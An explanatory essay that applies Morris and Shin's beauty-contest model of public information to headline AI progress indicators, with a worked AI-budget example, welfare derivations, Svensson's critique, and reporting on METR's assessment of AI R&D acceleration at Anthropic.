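# The social value of public information and overreaction to headline AI progress indicators

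## Public and private signals, and the AI numbers everyone watches

Economists who study the social value of public information ask whether a group of people does better when all of them receive the same news. More accurate news generally helps a person who is deciding alone. The benefit to a group is less obvious when each member also cares what the others will do, because people then also use the shared news to guess how the rest will act. Any mistake in the news affects everyone's decisions at once.

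The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin gave this idea its standard form in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). They had central banks and financial markets in mind, but artificial intelligence now has closely watched figures too, and one prominent number could lead investors, companies and governments to make the same mistake, either by rushing or by doing too little. Morris and Shin proved their result in a model, and any conclusion about whether the people who act on AI news resemble the people in that model rests partly on inference.

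### The vocabulary

Shop owners might have to decide in November how late to stay open in December, before they can know how much customers will spend. Economists call the true state that people are trying to judge, here December spending, the *fundamental* and write it as θ (theta). For AI, θ is the actual level or pace of progress, which is harder to define than a month's sales. A single θ is a simplification, because progress can differ between kinds of task. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found continued rapid gains on some tasks but much weaker performance on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

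Each shop owner knows her own November takings. That is a *private signal* (x), evidence that only one actor holds. A bank's own trial of an AI assistant is a private signal, and so are an AI developer's test results for models that it has not released. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had three such models by the autumn of 2026, with training runs that ended between July and October, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

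Suppose that the local chamber of commerce also prints a forecast of December spending and posts it in the middle of the street. The forecast is a *public signal* (y), meaning evidence that everyone sees and that everyone knows everyone sees. If the chamber had instead slipped the forecast under each door in an unmarked envelope, every owner would know the figure but none would know that the neighbours knew it. Economists call a fact *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

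METR's time-horizon chart is the nearest thing in AI to the notice in the street. METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, measures each task's length by how long the people took, and estimates how long a task each model can complete at a given success rate, often 50%. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that on some days the tech world seems to hang on the latest update to this one graph.

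The *precision* of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error, so a more accurate signal has higher precision. If the chamber's forecast typically misses by half as much as an owner's guess from her own till, it has four times the precision, because variance goes with the square of the error. The usual symbols are α (alpha) for the precision of the public signal and β (beta) for that of the private one. Signals about AI progress can be imprecise too. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, but warned that the true multiple might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Infobae's headline gave only the doubling, and the range appeared further down the page.

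Private and public signals differ in whether their errors cancel out across a group, which matters as well as their accuracy. A burst pipe lowered one owner's sales for a week and a coach party raised another's, but across a long street such distortions roughly cancel out. An error in the chamber's forecast does not, because every owner has read the same forecast. This shared error is called *common noise* (η, eta). If METR's tasks happened to suit the newest models unusually well, everyone who relied on the chart would be wrong in the same direction.

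The last basic term is the *coordination motive* (r), the weight, from 0 to 1, that an actor puts on matching others rather than the fundamental. An owner with r at 0 cares only about how many customers there will be, while one with r near 1 cares almost entirely about whether the neighbouring shops will be open. In AI, a fund manager whose clients compare her every quarter with other fund managers plausibly has a high r, and so does a government that would accept strict rules only if its rivals did. Morris and Shin quote the economist Paul Krugman's 2001 suggestion that companies making investment decisions had begun to copy the hair-trigger habits of financial investors. If he was right, r had risen outside the stock market too.

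### Keynes's newspaper competition

The idea that people might rationally try to match each other's opinions is much older than the model. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preference of all the competitors.

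To win Keynes's newspaper beauty contest, a reader should pick the faces she expects the others to pick, rather than the ones she finds prettiest. The others are reasoning the same way, so knowing which faces most people really like does not help her much. She has to work out what average opinion expects average opinion to be, which Keynes called the third degree. He believed that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

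Keynes gave an example from the stock market. If an investor believes that a share's long-run yield justifies a price of 30, but also that the market will price it at 20 in three months, it is not sensible to buy it now for 25. He thought this attention to short-term prices was an inevitable result of markets in which people can sell at any moment, not a "wrong-headed propensity".

Keynes thought that expert investors mostly used their skill to foresee shifts in the conventional valuation a little ahead of everyone else, rather than to correct the crowd. An investor who held out for long-run value needed more money and would look rash to the committees that employed him. Keynes observed that failing conventionally does less harm to a professional's reputation than succeeding unconventionally.

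### How Morris and Shin made it a model

Morris and Shin wrote the first version of their paper for an October 2000 conference in Frankfurt on the transparency of monetary policy. Germany's central bank issued a version as *Welfare effects of public information* (2000). By July 2001 the paper was circulating from Yale as *The CNBC Effect* (2001), a title that recalls the American business-news channel. The *American Economic Review* published it under its present title in December 2002.

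Morris and Shin's practical concern was official statistics. They mention that Australia had switched from monthly to quarterly trade balance figures because noise in the monthly numbers was making financial markets too volatile. They also cite faulty British earnings data, which observers blamed for unjustifiably tight credit in the spring and summer of 1998.

In the model, a very large number of people each choose an action, represented as a point on a line. Each person loses more the farther her action is from the true state, θ. She also competes to guess what the others will do, and does better the closer her action is to theirs. The coordination motive r sets how much this competition counts relative to being close to θ.

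Morris and Shin made the race zero-sum, so the good guessers win what the bad guessers lose. Matching therefore adds nothing to the total, and society gains only when people's actions lie close to θ. Their conclusions depend heavily on this assumption. The street of shops does not satisfy it, because opening late together may bring every shop more customers.

If everyone knew θ, everyone would choose it. When people have imperfect information and the public signal is their only evidence, they follow it, and making it more accurate always helps. When they also have private signals, they give the public signal more weight than its precision alone would justify, and give their own evidence less. This is called *overweighting*.

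The reason is *higher-order beliefs*, which are beliefs about what others believe, or about what others believe that others believe. *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) explains this with an investor who has one private and one public signal, both equally good at predicting what an asset will pay. She weighs them equally when she predicts the payment. When she predicts what other investors expect on average, she puts more weight on the public signal, because she knows the others have seen it but not her private one. Anyone who wants to match others must also predict what they expect, and so gives the public signal extra weight. The size of that extra weight depends on r and on the precisions of the two signals.

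Morris and Shin use "overreact" for this extra weight. It is clearer to separate the weight from its consequences, since overweighting may or may not do harm. *Overreaction* here means collective action that goes too far because people overweight a public signal. If the chamber's forecast is too high, for example, the whole street pays evening staff who have no customers. *Complacency* means too little collective action because people overweight a public signal that understates the fundamental or lags behind it. In that case, the shops close at six while customers are still walking past. For AI, an inflated score might lead companies to dismiss staff they still need, and a test too narrow to detect a dangerous new ability might leave governments unprepared.

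The harm from such errors depends partly on whether society loses mainly when the average action is wrong or mainly when actions are widely spread. The *relative cost of shared error* (λ, lambda) expresses the first loss compared with the second. Morris and Shin point out that overweighting public information does more damage where the average matters, because averaging cancels private errors but not common noise.

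"Social Value of Public Information", a 2002 paper by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, concludes that a more accurate public signal can sometimes leave people worse off, especially when they already have good private information. The economist Lars Svensson replied that this happens only in very special circumstances.

### Neither panic nor herding

In Morris and Shin's model, people overweight the public signal because they want to coordinate with one another, even though they all reason correctly. Everyday talk of market "overreaction", by contrast, suggests panic and poor judgement.

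Herding is also a different mechanism. In herding, people copy what others have already done, as when diners pick the fuller of two restaurants, so their choices no longer reflect their private evidence. In Morris and Shin's model, people see no earlier actions. Each person responds separately to a shared signal and gives their own private evidence less weight.

### The numbers

A *headline indicator* is a single widely reported number or announcement that people take as a measure of AI progress. Four kinds matter most. The first row covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and the second covers compute, which is the computing power used to build or run a model.

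| Kind of indicator | Who publishes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores and task-length estimates | Developers when they launch a model; outside evaluators such as METR | Investors, company strategists, officials, forecasters |
| Compute and cost figures | Developers and cloud companies; research groups that estimate what companies leave out | Investors in chips and power; officials who write export rules |
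| Revenue figures | Developers, or journalists with inside sources | Shareholders, lenders, rival developers |
| Agency announcements | Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Legislators, other governments, the developers themselves |

METR's chart has the best-documented readership. The finance podcast Odd Lots, in *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), discussed how investors use it as an argument for buying AI shares. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises policymakers to watch the slope of its curve more than the latest point. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) lists enthusiasts who see it as proof that human-level AI is close, safety campaigners who see a coming catastrophe, and chief executives who have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The chart measures none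 of this directly. Its tasks at the time covered only programming and AI research, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts built on it greatly overstate what AI can do in real research work.

So the chart is public in roughly the sense that the model requires, and it may well contain common noise. But Morris and Shin assume that everyone reads the public signal the same way, whereas enthusiasts and campaigners draw opposite lessons from the same curve, as the Star's list shows. If the curve is too steep, both groups will expect powerful AI too soon, but they may respond differently.

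METR's study of Anthropic shows how a private signal can lose much of its supporting evidence when it becomes public. From August to October 2026, METR's researchers examined confidential data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR could state its main conclusions freely in the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the cuts by saying the details could help others go faster, but conceded that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

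The inside and outside views had differed before. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version of an August report that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. In the confidential version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

After METR's report came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it had moved many people towards earlier dates for powerful AI. This puzzled him, since employees of the AI companies had been saying much the same thing for months. The report may have had more influence than their scattered warnings because everyone was discussing it, as the model predicts. Readers may also trust METR more than they trust companies describing their own products, in which case their response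 would reflect the report's greater precision rather than overweighting. Some of the evidence was also new, because METR had included scores from AI models the public had never seen.

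## Why the wish to match others gives public signals extra weight

Morris and Shin's model gives the weight that a public signal deserves for its accuracy alone and the weight it gets from people who also want to match one another. Telling whether METR's report owed its influence to its accuracy or to its prominence would require both numbers.

### The choice each person faces

Suppose many companies are setting their AI budgets, with one manager deciding in each. Budgets and the level of AI progress (θ) are measured in points on the same scale, so a manager who knew that progress was at 50 and didn't care what other companies did would choose a budget of 50. Each manager has a private signal (x), the result of her own company's trial of AI tools. All of them have also seen the same public signal (y), a benchmark score reported in every newspaper.

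The score is typically off by 10 points and a trial by 5, so a trial is four times as precise. Only the ratio matters here, so let the score's precision (α) be 1 and a trial's precision (β) be 4. Let the coordination motive (r) be 3/4, which means a manager cares three times as much about being close to the other budgets as about being close to θ. These figures are illustrative, and real companies may be quite different.

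In the model, a manager who chooses the budget a receives

−(1 − r)(a − θ)² − r(L − L̄)

The first part is her penalty for missing θ. L is the average squared distance between her budget and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of L across all managers. Subtracting L̄ makes the competition to match zero-sum. But she is one of a huge number of managers, so her choice doesn't affect L̄ and she can ignore it.

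L equals (a − ā)², where ā is the average budget, plus a term for how spread out the other budgets are. She cannot change that spread either. Her problem is therefore to make (1 − r)(a − θ)² + r(a − ā)² as small as possible, and the budget that does this is (1 − r)θ + rā. Since she knows neither θ nor ā, she uses her expectation, E, of each:

a = (1 − r)E(θ) + rE(ā)

Economists call this her *best response*. In the example, it is a quarter of her estimate of progress plus three quarters of her guess at the average budget.

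The extra weight on public signals does not depend on anyone winning at someone else's expense. *Knowing What Others Know*, by Hellwig and Veldkamp, leaves out L̄, the term that makes the game zero-sum, and arrives at the same kind of best response. In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) describe investors who want to move together because a new sector becomes more profitable as more people invest in it. These investors also give public news extra weight. Whether the extra weight does harm may still depend on the zero-sum assumption.

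### Solving for the weights

Start with a manager who only wants to estimate θ. She should weigh her two signals by their precision, which gives

E(θ) = (αy + βx)/(α + β) = 0.2y + 0.8x

Say that progress really stands at 50, the score is 60, and her trial happened to get it exactly right. Her estimate is 52.

Now she has to guess the average budget. If all the other managers spent according to their own estimates, the average would be 0.2 times the score plus 0.8 times the average trial. Errors in the trials cancel out, so the average trial equals θ, which she believes to be 52. She therefore expects an average budget of 53.6, and her best response is a quarter of 52 plus three quarters of 53.6, or 53.2, which is equivalent to giving the score a weight of 0.32.

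But the other managers can make the same calculation. If she expects all of them to give the score a weight of 0.32, her own best weight rises to about 0.39. If she expects 0.39 from them, it rises to about 0.44, and so on in smaller and smaller steps towards 0.5, where the process stops. When the others give the score a weight of 0.5, she expects an average budget of 56. Her best budget is then a quarter of 52 plus three quarters of 56, or 55, which is also what a weight of 0.5 gives her.

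Morris and Shin get there in one step, by guessing the form of the answer and then checking it. Suppose that everyone gives the public signal some weight w and the private signal the rest, 1 − w. The average action is then wy + (1 − w)θ. Putting this into the best response shows that the manager's own best weight on her private signal is (1 − rw)β/(α + β). In an *equilibrium*, where nobody would gain by changing her choice alone, this must equal the 1 − w that everyone else is using. Solving for w gives

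w = α/(α + (1 − r)β)

The weight w differs from the accuracy-based weight, α/(α + β), only in that β is multiplied by 1 − r. In the example, w is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, while the accuracy-based weight is 0.2.

A score that is 10 points too high therefore raises the average budget by 5 points, although its accuracy would justify only 2. The manager whose trial was right believes that progress stands at 52 but knowingly spends 55. If AI spending works like this, anyone who infers companies' beliefs from their budgets will overestimate how much a headline changed managers' beliefs.

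The same weights make budgets more alike. A typical trial error of 5 points would move a manager's budget by 4 points if she weighted signals by accuracy alone, but in equilibrium it moves her budget by only 2.5. Angeletos and Pavan describe a tradeoff in which, when people want to match, errors in public information move the total more and errors in private information scatter individuals less. An outsider could easily mistake the similar budgets for independent agreement.

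### One forecaster with a worse trial

Huo and Pedroni (2020) show in *A Single-Judge Solution to Beauty Contests* that, in equilibrium, each person uses her signals exactly as a lone forecaster would who cared only about θ but whose private evidence was less precise by the fraction r. In the example, β drops from 4 to 1, so the manager treats a trial that typically misses by 5 points as though it missed by 10. The trial then counts as no more precise than the score, and she gives the two equal weight.

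Because of this equivalence, researchers cannot tell from total AI spending alone whether managers have a strong wish to match each other or poor private evidence. If the trials really did miss by 10 points and managers had no interest in matching, the average budget would respond to the score in the same way. Huo and Pedroni point out that differences between individuals can help. With poor trials and no wish to match, a typical budget would be 5 points away from the average, compared with 2.5 points when managers have good trials and want to match. Researchers would therefore need figures for individual companies and some idea of how accurate their trials were.

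### Beliefs about beliefs

There is a second route to the same answer, through higher-order beliefs. The average budget that a manager is trying to predict is itself made of other managers' estimates of θ and their predictions of the average budget. Those predictions can be broken down in the same way, and repeating this gives

a = (1 − r)[E(θ) + rE(Ē(θ)) + r²E(Ē(Ē(θ))) + …]

where Ē is the average expectation across all managers. Her budget is a weighted average of her estimate of progress, her estimate of the others' average estimate, her estimate of what they on average take that average to be, and so on without end. Each level counts for three quarters as much as the one before.

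The manager with the accurate trial believes that progress, θ, stands at 52. To estimate the others' average estimate, she assumes that they all give the score of 60 a weight of 0.2 and that their trials average θ, so she gets 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 52 = 53.6. To estimate what the others, on average, think the average estimate is, she repeats the calculation with 53.6 in place of 52 and gets 54.88. Each further belief is 0.2 times the score plus 0.8 times the previous belief, so the beliefs move closer and closer to 60.

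| Level of belief | Weight on the score | Her belief, in points | Share of her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own estimate of progress | 0.2 | 52.0 | 25% |
| What others estimate on average | 0.36 | 53.6 | 19% |
| What others think the average estimate is | 0.488 | 54.9 | 14% |
| One level higher | 0.590 | 55.9 | 11% |
| All higher levels together | 0.795 on average | 58.0 on average | 32% |

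Multiplying each weight by its share and adding the products gives 0.5 again. In general, the weight on the public signal at the kth level of belief is 1 − μᵏ, where μ (mu) is β/(α + β), or 0.8 here.

Allen and colleagues compare this climb to a process with a state that it can enter but never leave. At each level, a fifth of the weight still on the true state moves to the public signal and stays there. Each person is no less sure of her own trial, but it becomes less and less useful for predicting what people think other people think.

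A manager's forecast of her own later forecast should equal her present one, because if she expects to change her mind tomorrow, she should change it now. Economists call this the law of iterated expectations. It fails for the average of many people's expectations when they hold different evidence, and Morris and Shin trace all the extra weight on public signals to this failure. If the law held for averages, every entry in the table's third column would be 52 and the manager would spend 52.

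The first derivation, which guesses that everyone uses fixed weights and then checks the guess, shows that an equilibrium exists. It doesn't rule out others in which people use their signals differently. The second derivation works through the levels of belief without that guess and gives the same weights, so Morris and Shin conclude that the equilibrium is the only one.

The model assumes bell-shaped errors, and Allen and colleagues note that with other kinds of error, the weight on public information may not rise at every level of beliefs about others' beliefs. But as long as people start from common assumptions about how the world and their signals work, beliefs at higher and higher levels still approach what the public information alone would imply.

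Managers can give the score extra weight without reasoning through endless levels. A manager who thinks just one step ahead, expecting everyone else to spend according to her own estimate, gives it a weight of 0.32, which is 60% more than its accuracy warrants. As Huo and Pedroni's lone forecaster shows, someone could even reach the equilibrium weights without thinking about levels at all, by giving her own evidence less weight. In the laboratory experiments of Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015), *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*, people seem to respond in the predicted direction, though more weakly than predicted.

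### When the headline is too low or out of date

Overweighting a public signal does not favour hype over complacency. *The Collective Wisdom of Beauty Contests* (Martimort and Stole, 2011) shows that the experts' collective estimate is unbiased in every equilibrium of a contest of this general kind, whatever the structure of their private information. The extra weight makes the group's mistakes larger but does not push them in either direction on average. For example, if the score is 40 when progress is 50, the average budget falls to 45, whereas it would be 48 if accuracy were the only aim.

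A headline can also be too low because it has stopped moving. Since the average action is wy + (1 − w)θ, it falls short of θ by

w(θ − y)

which is the weight on the headline times the gap between the truth and the headline. Suppose that progress climbs from 50 to 70 while the score stays at 50, perhaps because the test has become too easy to register further gains. The managers' trials pick up the improvement, but the average budget reaches only 60. Had the managers gone by accuracy, it would have reached 66.

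When a new test reports the true value of 70, the average budget jumps by 10 points, although progress has not changed that day. The companies would be making up for earlier complacency, but commentators might well call the jump an overreaction to the new score.

The calculation assumes that managers still treat the old score as a fair reading of current progress, but sensible managers would allow for its age. Suppose they all treat it as a quarter as precise as before, and everyone knows this. Its weight in equilibrium drops from 0.5 to 0.2, and its accuracy-based weight drops to about 0.06. The average budget is now 4 points short of the truth rather than 10, but it would be only about 1 point short if managers used the accuracy-based weight.

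The problem is worse if managers recognise it privately but do not know that others have too. If a manager is certain that the score is out of date and that progress stands at 70, but still expects the average budget to be 60, her best response is a quarter of 70 plus three quarters of 60, or 62.5. A company can therefore know that a benchmark no longer measures anything useful and still largely follow it, because it expects its competitors to do so.

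Old shared assumptions can have this effect even without a headline. Morris and Shin's managers start with no view of θ, but Huo and Pedroni give everyone the same starting expectation, which enters the formula like another public signal. Suppose this expectation is as precise as the score. The expectation, the score and the trial then each get a third of the weight, although weighting by accuracy alone would give the trial two thirds. If the starting expectation is 40, the score is 50 and the truth is 60, the average budget is 50, compared with 55 under weighting by accuracy alone.

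Huo and Pedroni also study a version of the model in which the true state keeps changing and people learn about it gradually. After a sudden change, higher levels of belief, meaning beliefs about what others believe, move less than lower ones and take longer to peak. This slows the average action too, because the equivalent lone forecaster gives less weight to new private evidence and more to her earlier beliefs.

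Allen and colleagues found similar sluggishness in asset prices. In the simplest version of their argument, each trader cares only about the price in the next round, so today's price depends on what traders expect others to expect, with one level of belief for each round left before the asset pays out. Suppose a share is worth 50 based on public information but is really worth 70, and traders' private evidence is again four times as precise as the public information. The price is only about 52 with ten rounds left, about 57 with five left, and 66 with one left, even though no new information has arrived. If AI shares worked like this, prices would be slow to reflect good private evidence, whether of fast progress or of disappointment.

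### Weak, strong and negative wishes to match

The weight on the headline depends heavily on r, which is also the hardest quantity to observe. The weights below assume that the score and the trials have the same precision as before.

| Coordination motive (r) | Weight on the score | Effect of a 10-point overstatement on the average budget |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.14 | 1.4 points |
| 0 | 0.20 | 2 points |
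| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 points |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 3.3 points |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 points |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 7.1 points |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 9.6 points |

When r is 0, managers weigh the score and their own trials only by accuracy, and the effect disappears. A mild wish to match makes little difference. Even at 0.5, the score's error moves the average budget by only 1.3 points more than it should. The weight on the score then rises steeply, and at 0.99 managers practically copy the score and nearly ignore their trials.

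If r were exactly 1, θ would drop out of the best response, and any budget would do as long as everyone expected everyone else to choose it. The model therefore requires r to be less than 1. A signal that everyone knows to be worthless then has an α of 0 and gets no weight, however strongly people want to match. So the model can explain why a somewhat informative AI benchmark gets too much attention, but not why people would rush to react to a number that everyone knows to be meaningless. Economists study signals of that kind, which coordinate people despite having nothing to do with the fundamentals, in a separate literature on "sunspots".

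The extra weight also depends on how good the private evidence is. If managers have no useful trials, they should follow the score anyway, and the wish to match changes nothing. If their trials are excellent, they give the score little weight, but still several times what accuracy alone would justify. For example, with r at 3/4 and trials 40 times as precise as the score, managers who cared only about accuracy would give the score a weight of about 0.02, but in equilibrium they give it about 0.09. The multiple can approach 1/(1 − r), here 4, but can never exceed it. The distortion in points of budget is largest when private evidence is moderately better than the headline score. With r at 3/4, this happens when a trial is twice as precise as the score, and the weight is then 0.67 instead of 0.33.

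When r is negative, people would rather differ from one another. For example, a company that rents out computing power might want to build more data centres when AI is progressing quickly, but fewer when its rivals are building a lot, because their extra capacity would push prices down. If such companies all respond to the same encouraging score, they will all build at once, which each wants to avoid. So they give the score less weight than its accuracy warrants, and their private evidence more.

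Morris and Shin illustrate this with a problem the economist Roy Radner published in 1962. Two members of a team each estimate the same quantity, and their joint loss is larger when both err in the same direction. Relying on shared information would make them err together, so each does better to rely more on her own evidence than she would alone.

In the budget example, a wish to differ with an r of −0.5 reduces the weight on the score from 0.2 to about 0.14, and even an r close to −1 reduces it only to about 0.11. The wish to match can raise it almost to 1. Managers who want to differ rely more on their own trials, so errors in those trials affect their budgets more. A typical trial error moves a manager's budget by 4.3 points when r is −0.5, compared with 4 if she considers only accuracy and 2.5 when r is 3/4.

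The same motives affect which information people look for. Hellwig and Veldkamp show that people who want to act like others also want to know what others know, while those who want to act differently prefer to learn different things. A manager who wants to match her competitors has a reason to read the reports they read, even when she would learn more about AI from a less popular one.

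## When the extra weight does harm: Morris and Shin against Svensson

In the running example, managers give the benchmark score a weight of 0.5 because they want to match each other, although its accuracy justifies only 0.2. To find out whether this hurts them, we need a measure of how well the whole group does.

Morris and Shin measure welfare as the average of everyone's payoffs. The competition to match is zero-sum, so the matching part of the payoff averages out to zero across the group. After division by 1 − r, which only changes the scale, welfare is minus the average squared distance between the budgets and θ. The measure has to change where society gains from people moving together, as in some of the cases Angeletos and Pavan analyse.

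A budget misses θ by w times the score's error plus 1 − w times the error in that manager's own trial. The two errors are independent, so the expected squared miss is w²/α + (1 − w)²/β. Putting in the equilibrium weight, w = α/(α + (1 − r)β), gives expected welfare as

V(α) = −[α + β(1 − r)²]/[α + β(1 − r)]²

The best possible value of V is 0, when everyone hits θ exactly. In the example, a precision of 1 means a typical error of 10 points, so V = −0.25 means an average squared miss of 25, or a typical miss of 5 points.

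Without the score, managers rely on their trials and V is −0.25. The score, which typically misses by 10 points, lowers V to −0.3125, and the typical budget misses by 5.6 points. Managers would be better off if the newspapers had never printed it, but no single manager can gain by ignoring it, because the others will still use it. If they could all agree to weigh the score by its accuracy, V would be −0.20 and the typical budget would miss by 4.5 points.

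### When a better score makes things worse

The table keeps β at 4 and r at 3/4 and changes only the accuracy of the score.

| Typical error of the score | Precision (α) | Weight managers give it | Weight its accuracy justifies | V | Typical miss of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 5.0 points |
| 20 points | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.32 | 5.7 points |
| 14.1 points | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.333 | 5.8 points |
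| 10 points | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.3125 | 5.6 points |
| 7.1 points | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.25 | 5.0 points |
| 5 points | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.17 | 4.1 points |

Suppose the testers reduce a score's typical miss from 20 points to 14, and managers respond by raising its weight from 0.20 to 0.33. The score's error now adds 22 to the average squared miss instead of 16, because managers give it so much more weight. Errors in the trials add 11 instead of 16, so the total rises from 32 to 33. Once α passes 0.5, further improvements in the score more than offset the effect of its growing weight, and welfare rises.

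The general condition comes from differentiating V with respect to α:

V′(α) = [α − (2r − 1)(1 − r)β]/[α + β(1 − r)]³

The denominator is positive, so a slightly more accurate score lowers welfare exactly when

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

With r at 3/4, the right side is 1/8, which puts the turning point at α = 0.5.

Managers overweight the score in every row of the table that has one, including the last, where they are clearly better off with it. So overweighting alone doesn't show that anyone is worse off. At α = 0.25, small improvements in accuracy make matters worse. At α = 1, the score in the running example, a more accurate score would help, but having no score would be better still. Showing that more accuracy would help therefore doesn't show that publishing the score was a good idea.

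Morris and Shin concluded that if private actors are already very well informed, officials should publish nothing more unless they are confident that it will be very precise. They also pointed out that when there is a limit to the precision officials can achieve, the best choice is either to publish at that limit or to publish nothing. In the example, an office whose best possible score has a precision of 1 should publish nothing, while an office that can reach 3 should publish the best score it can. Better private information, however, always raises welfare in the model.

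### Svensson's critique

Other economists had answered Morris and Shin by changing the model, but Svensson kept it and questioned how often the bad case could arise. In the title of his 2006 comment, he claims that their paper "Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con".

Svensson began with the condition for a more precise public signal to do harm. The ratio of public to private precision must be less than (2r − 1)(1 − r), where r is the weight people put on matching one another. If r is 1/2 or less, that expression is zero or negative and the condition can't hold, so people must care more about matching one another than about being right. The expression is never larger than 1/8, which it reaches only when r is 3/4. Even then, the private signal has to be more than eight times as precise as the public one. At an r of 5/8 or 7/8, it has to be more than 10⅔ times as precise.

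Svensson measures noise by its variance, so "eight times" corresponds to a typical error about 2.8 times as large, which makes the condition more plausible than it sounds. In the running example, making the score slightly more accurate does harm if its typical error is now more than 14 points and a company's own trial has a typical error of 5.

Svensson thought such a gap extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on collecting and analysing data than any private actor does. He cited work by Christina and David Romer in which the Federal Reserve's forecasts proved more accurate than private ones. He added that a central bank has an even greater advantage when the news concerns its own intentions. Morris and Shin had already granted the point about intentions, but they doubted that central bankers were better than anyone else at judging, say, the right level of share prices.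 The same distinction seems to apply to AI. An agency is an excellent source on its own plans, but it may be no better than a well-equipped company at judging the pace of progress. Whether AI indicators meet Svensson's threshold is an empirical question that the model can't settle.

He also asked when a public signal is better than none. With no signal, V is −1/β. Setting V(α) equal to this and simplifying leaves

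α = β(2r − 1)

Publishing a public signal more precise than this threshold is better than publishing nothing. Because r is below 1, the threshold is always below β, the precision of a private signal, so a public signal as precise as a private one is better than none. Svensson called equal precision a rather conservative benchmark. In the example, the threshold is 2, and publishing a score as accurate as the trials raises V from −0.25 to −0.17.

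Svensson argues that the cost of precision doesn't save the case against it. Morris and Shin had suggested that if precision is expensive, the best choice may often be to provide none. But an authority that sensibly chooses to provide some will stop where the benefit of a little more precision equals its cost. Since that cost is positive, the benefit must be too, so the authority can't have stopped where more precision does harm.

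### The reply, and why r matters so much

Morris and Shin, writing with the economist Hui Tong, replied in the same journal and accepted Svensson's conclusions. They noted, though, that the threshold for publishing at all can be high when r is close to 1, and that comparing publication with silence is more relevant to an official deciding whether to release a figure. Whether the figure is accurate enough then depends on the context.

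The next table shows what that means for the managers, whose trials still typically miss by 5 points.

| Coordination motive (r) | A slightly better score does harm if the score misses by more than | Publishing is worse than silence if the score misses by more than | Typical miss of a budget with the most damaging score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | never | never | 5 points or less |
| 0.6 | 17.7 points | 11.2 points | 5.1 points |
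| 0.75 | 14.1 points | 7.1 points | 5.8 points |
| 0.9 | 17.7 points | 5.6 points | 8.3 points |
| 0.99 | 50.5 points | 5.05 points | 25.1 points |

As r approaches 1, the two thresholds move apart. Managers with an r of 0.99 copy almost any reasonably accurate score, so nearly every improvement in it helps them. For the same reason, they would be better off without the score unless it is almost as accurate as their own trials. Svensson's figure of 1/8 accurately describes how rarely improving the score does harm, but it is little guide to how often publishing the score does harm.

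The last column shows the size of the harm, which Svensson and his opponents largely left aside. At an r of 3/4, the most damaging score possible raises the typical miss from 5 points to 5.8. At 0.99, a very poor score can raise it to 25. So when actors have only a moderate wish to match one another, both sides are arguing about a modest loss. A sceptic about the danger of headline numbers could reasonably base the case on that small loss and not on 1/8. The danger becomes serious if actors care about almost nothing except moving together, and it is hard to know which AI actors, if any, are like that.

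### Silence is rarely on offer

Svensson also objected to the comparison with silence. An α of zero means that people have no public information at all, which nobody can bring about because official statistics, private forecasts and newspapers already exist. He had made the same point in *Comment on Jeffrey D. Amato and Hyun Song Shin* (Svensson, 2003), about a model in which firms set prices. In that model, introducing poor public information could make inflation more volatile, but improving that information made inflation steadier. He argued that since some public information exists anyway, central banks should make it as good as they can.

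In the example, suppose managers already share a rough public impression of AI progress that typically misses by 20 points. V is then −0.32. If newspapers now print the benchmark score, and its error is unrelated to the error in the old impression, the precisions add up to 1.25 and V rises to −0.296. The score helps these managers, although it would hurt managers with no other public information. It helps whenever the older impression typically misses by less than about 26 points.

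This seems to me the strongest of Svensson's arguments when applied to AI, where people already have product launches, company statements and a great deal of commentary in common. But it depends on the errors being unrelated. If the new score repeats the mistakes of the old impression, it adds less accuracy than the sum suggests, and Morris, Shin and Tong gave an example of overlapping errors in which an authority might do better to discard some of its evidence.

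In his 2003 comment, Svensson also questioned the extra weight itself, asking how many levels of belief firms really work through. He proposed surveying firms on what they think the average price is, what they think other firms think it is, and so on, and admitted that he would have to think for a while before answering such questions himself.

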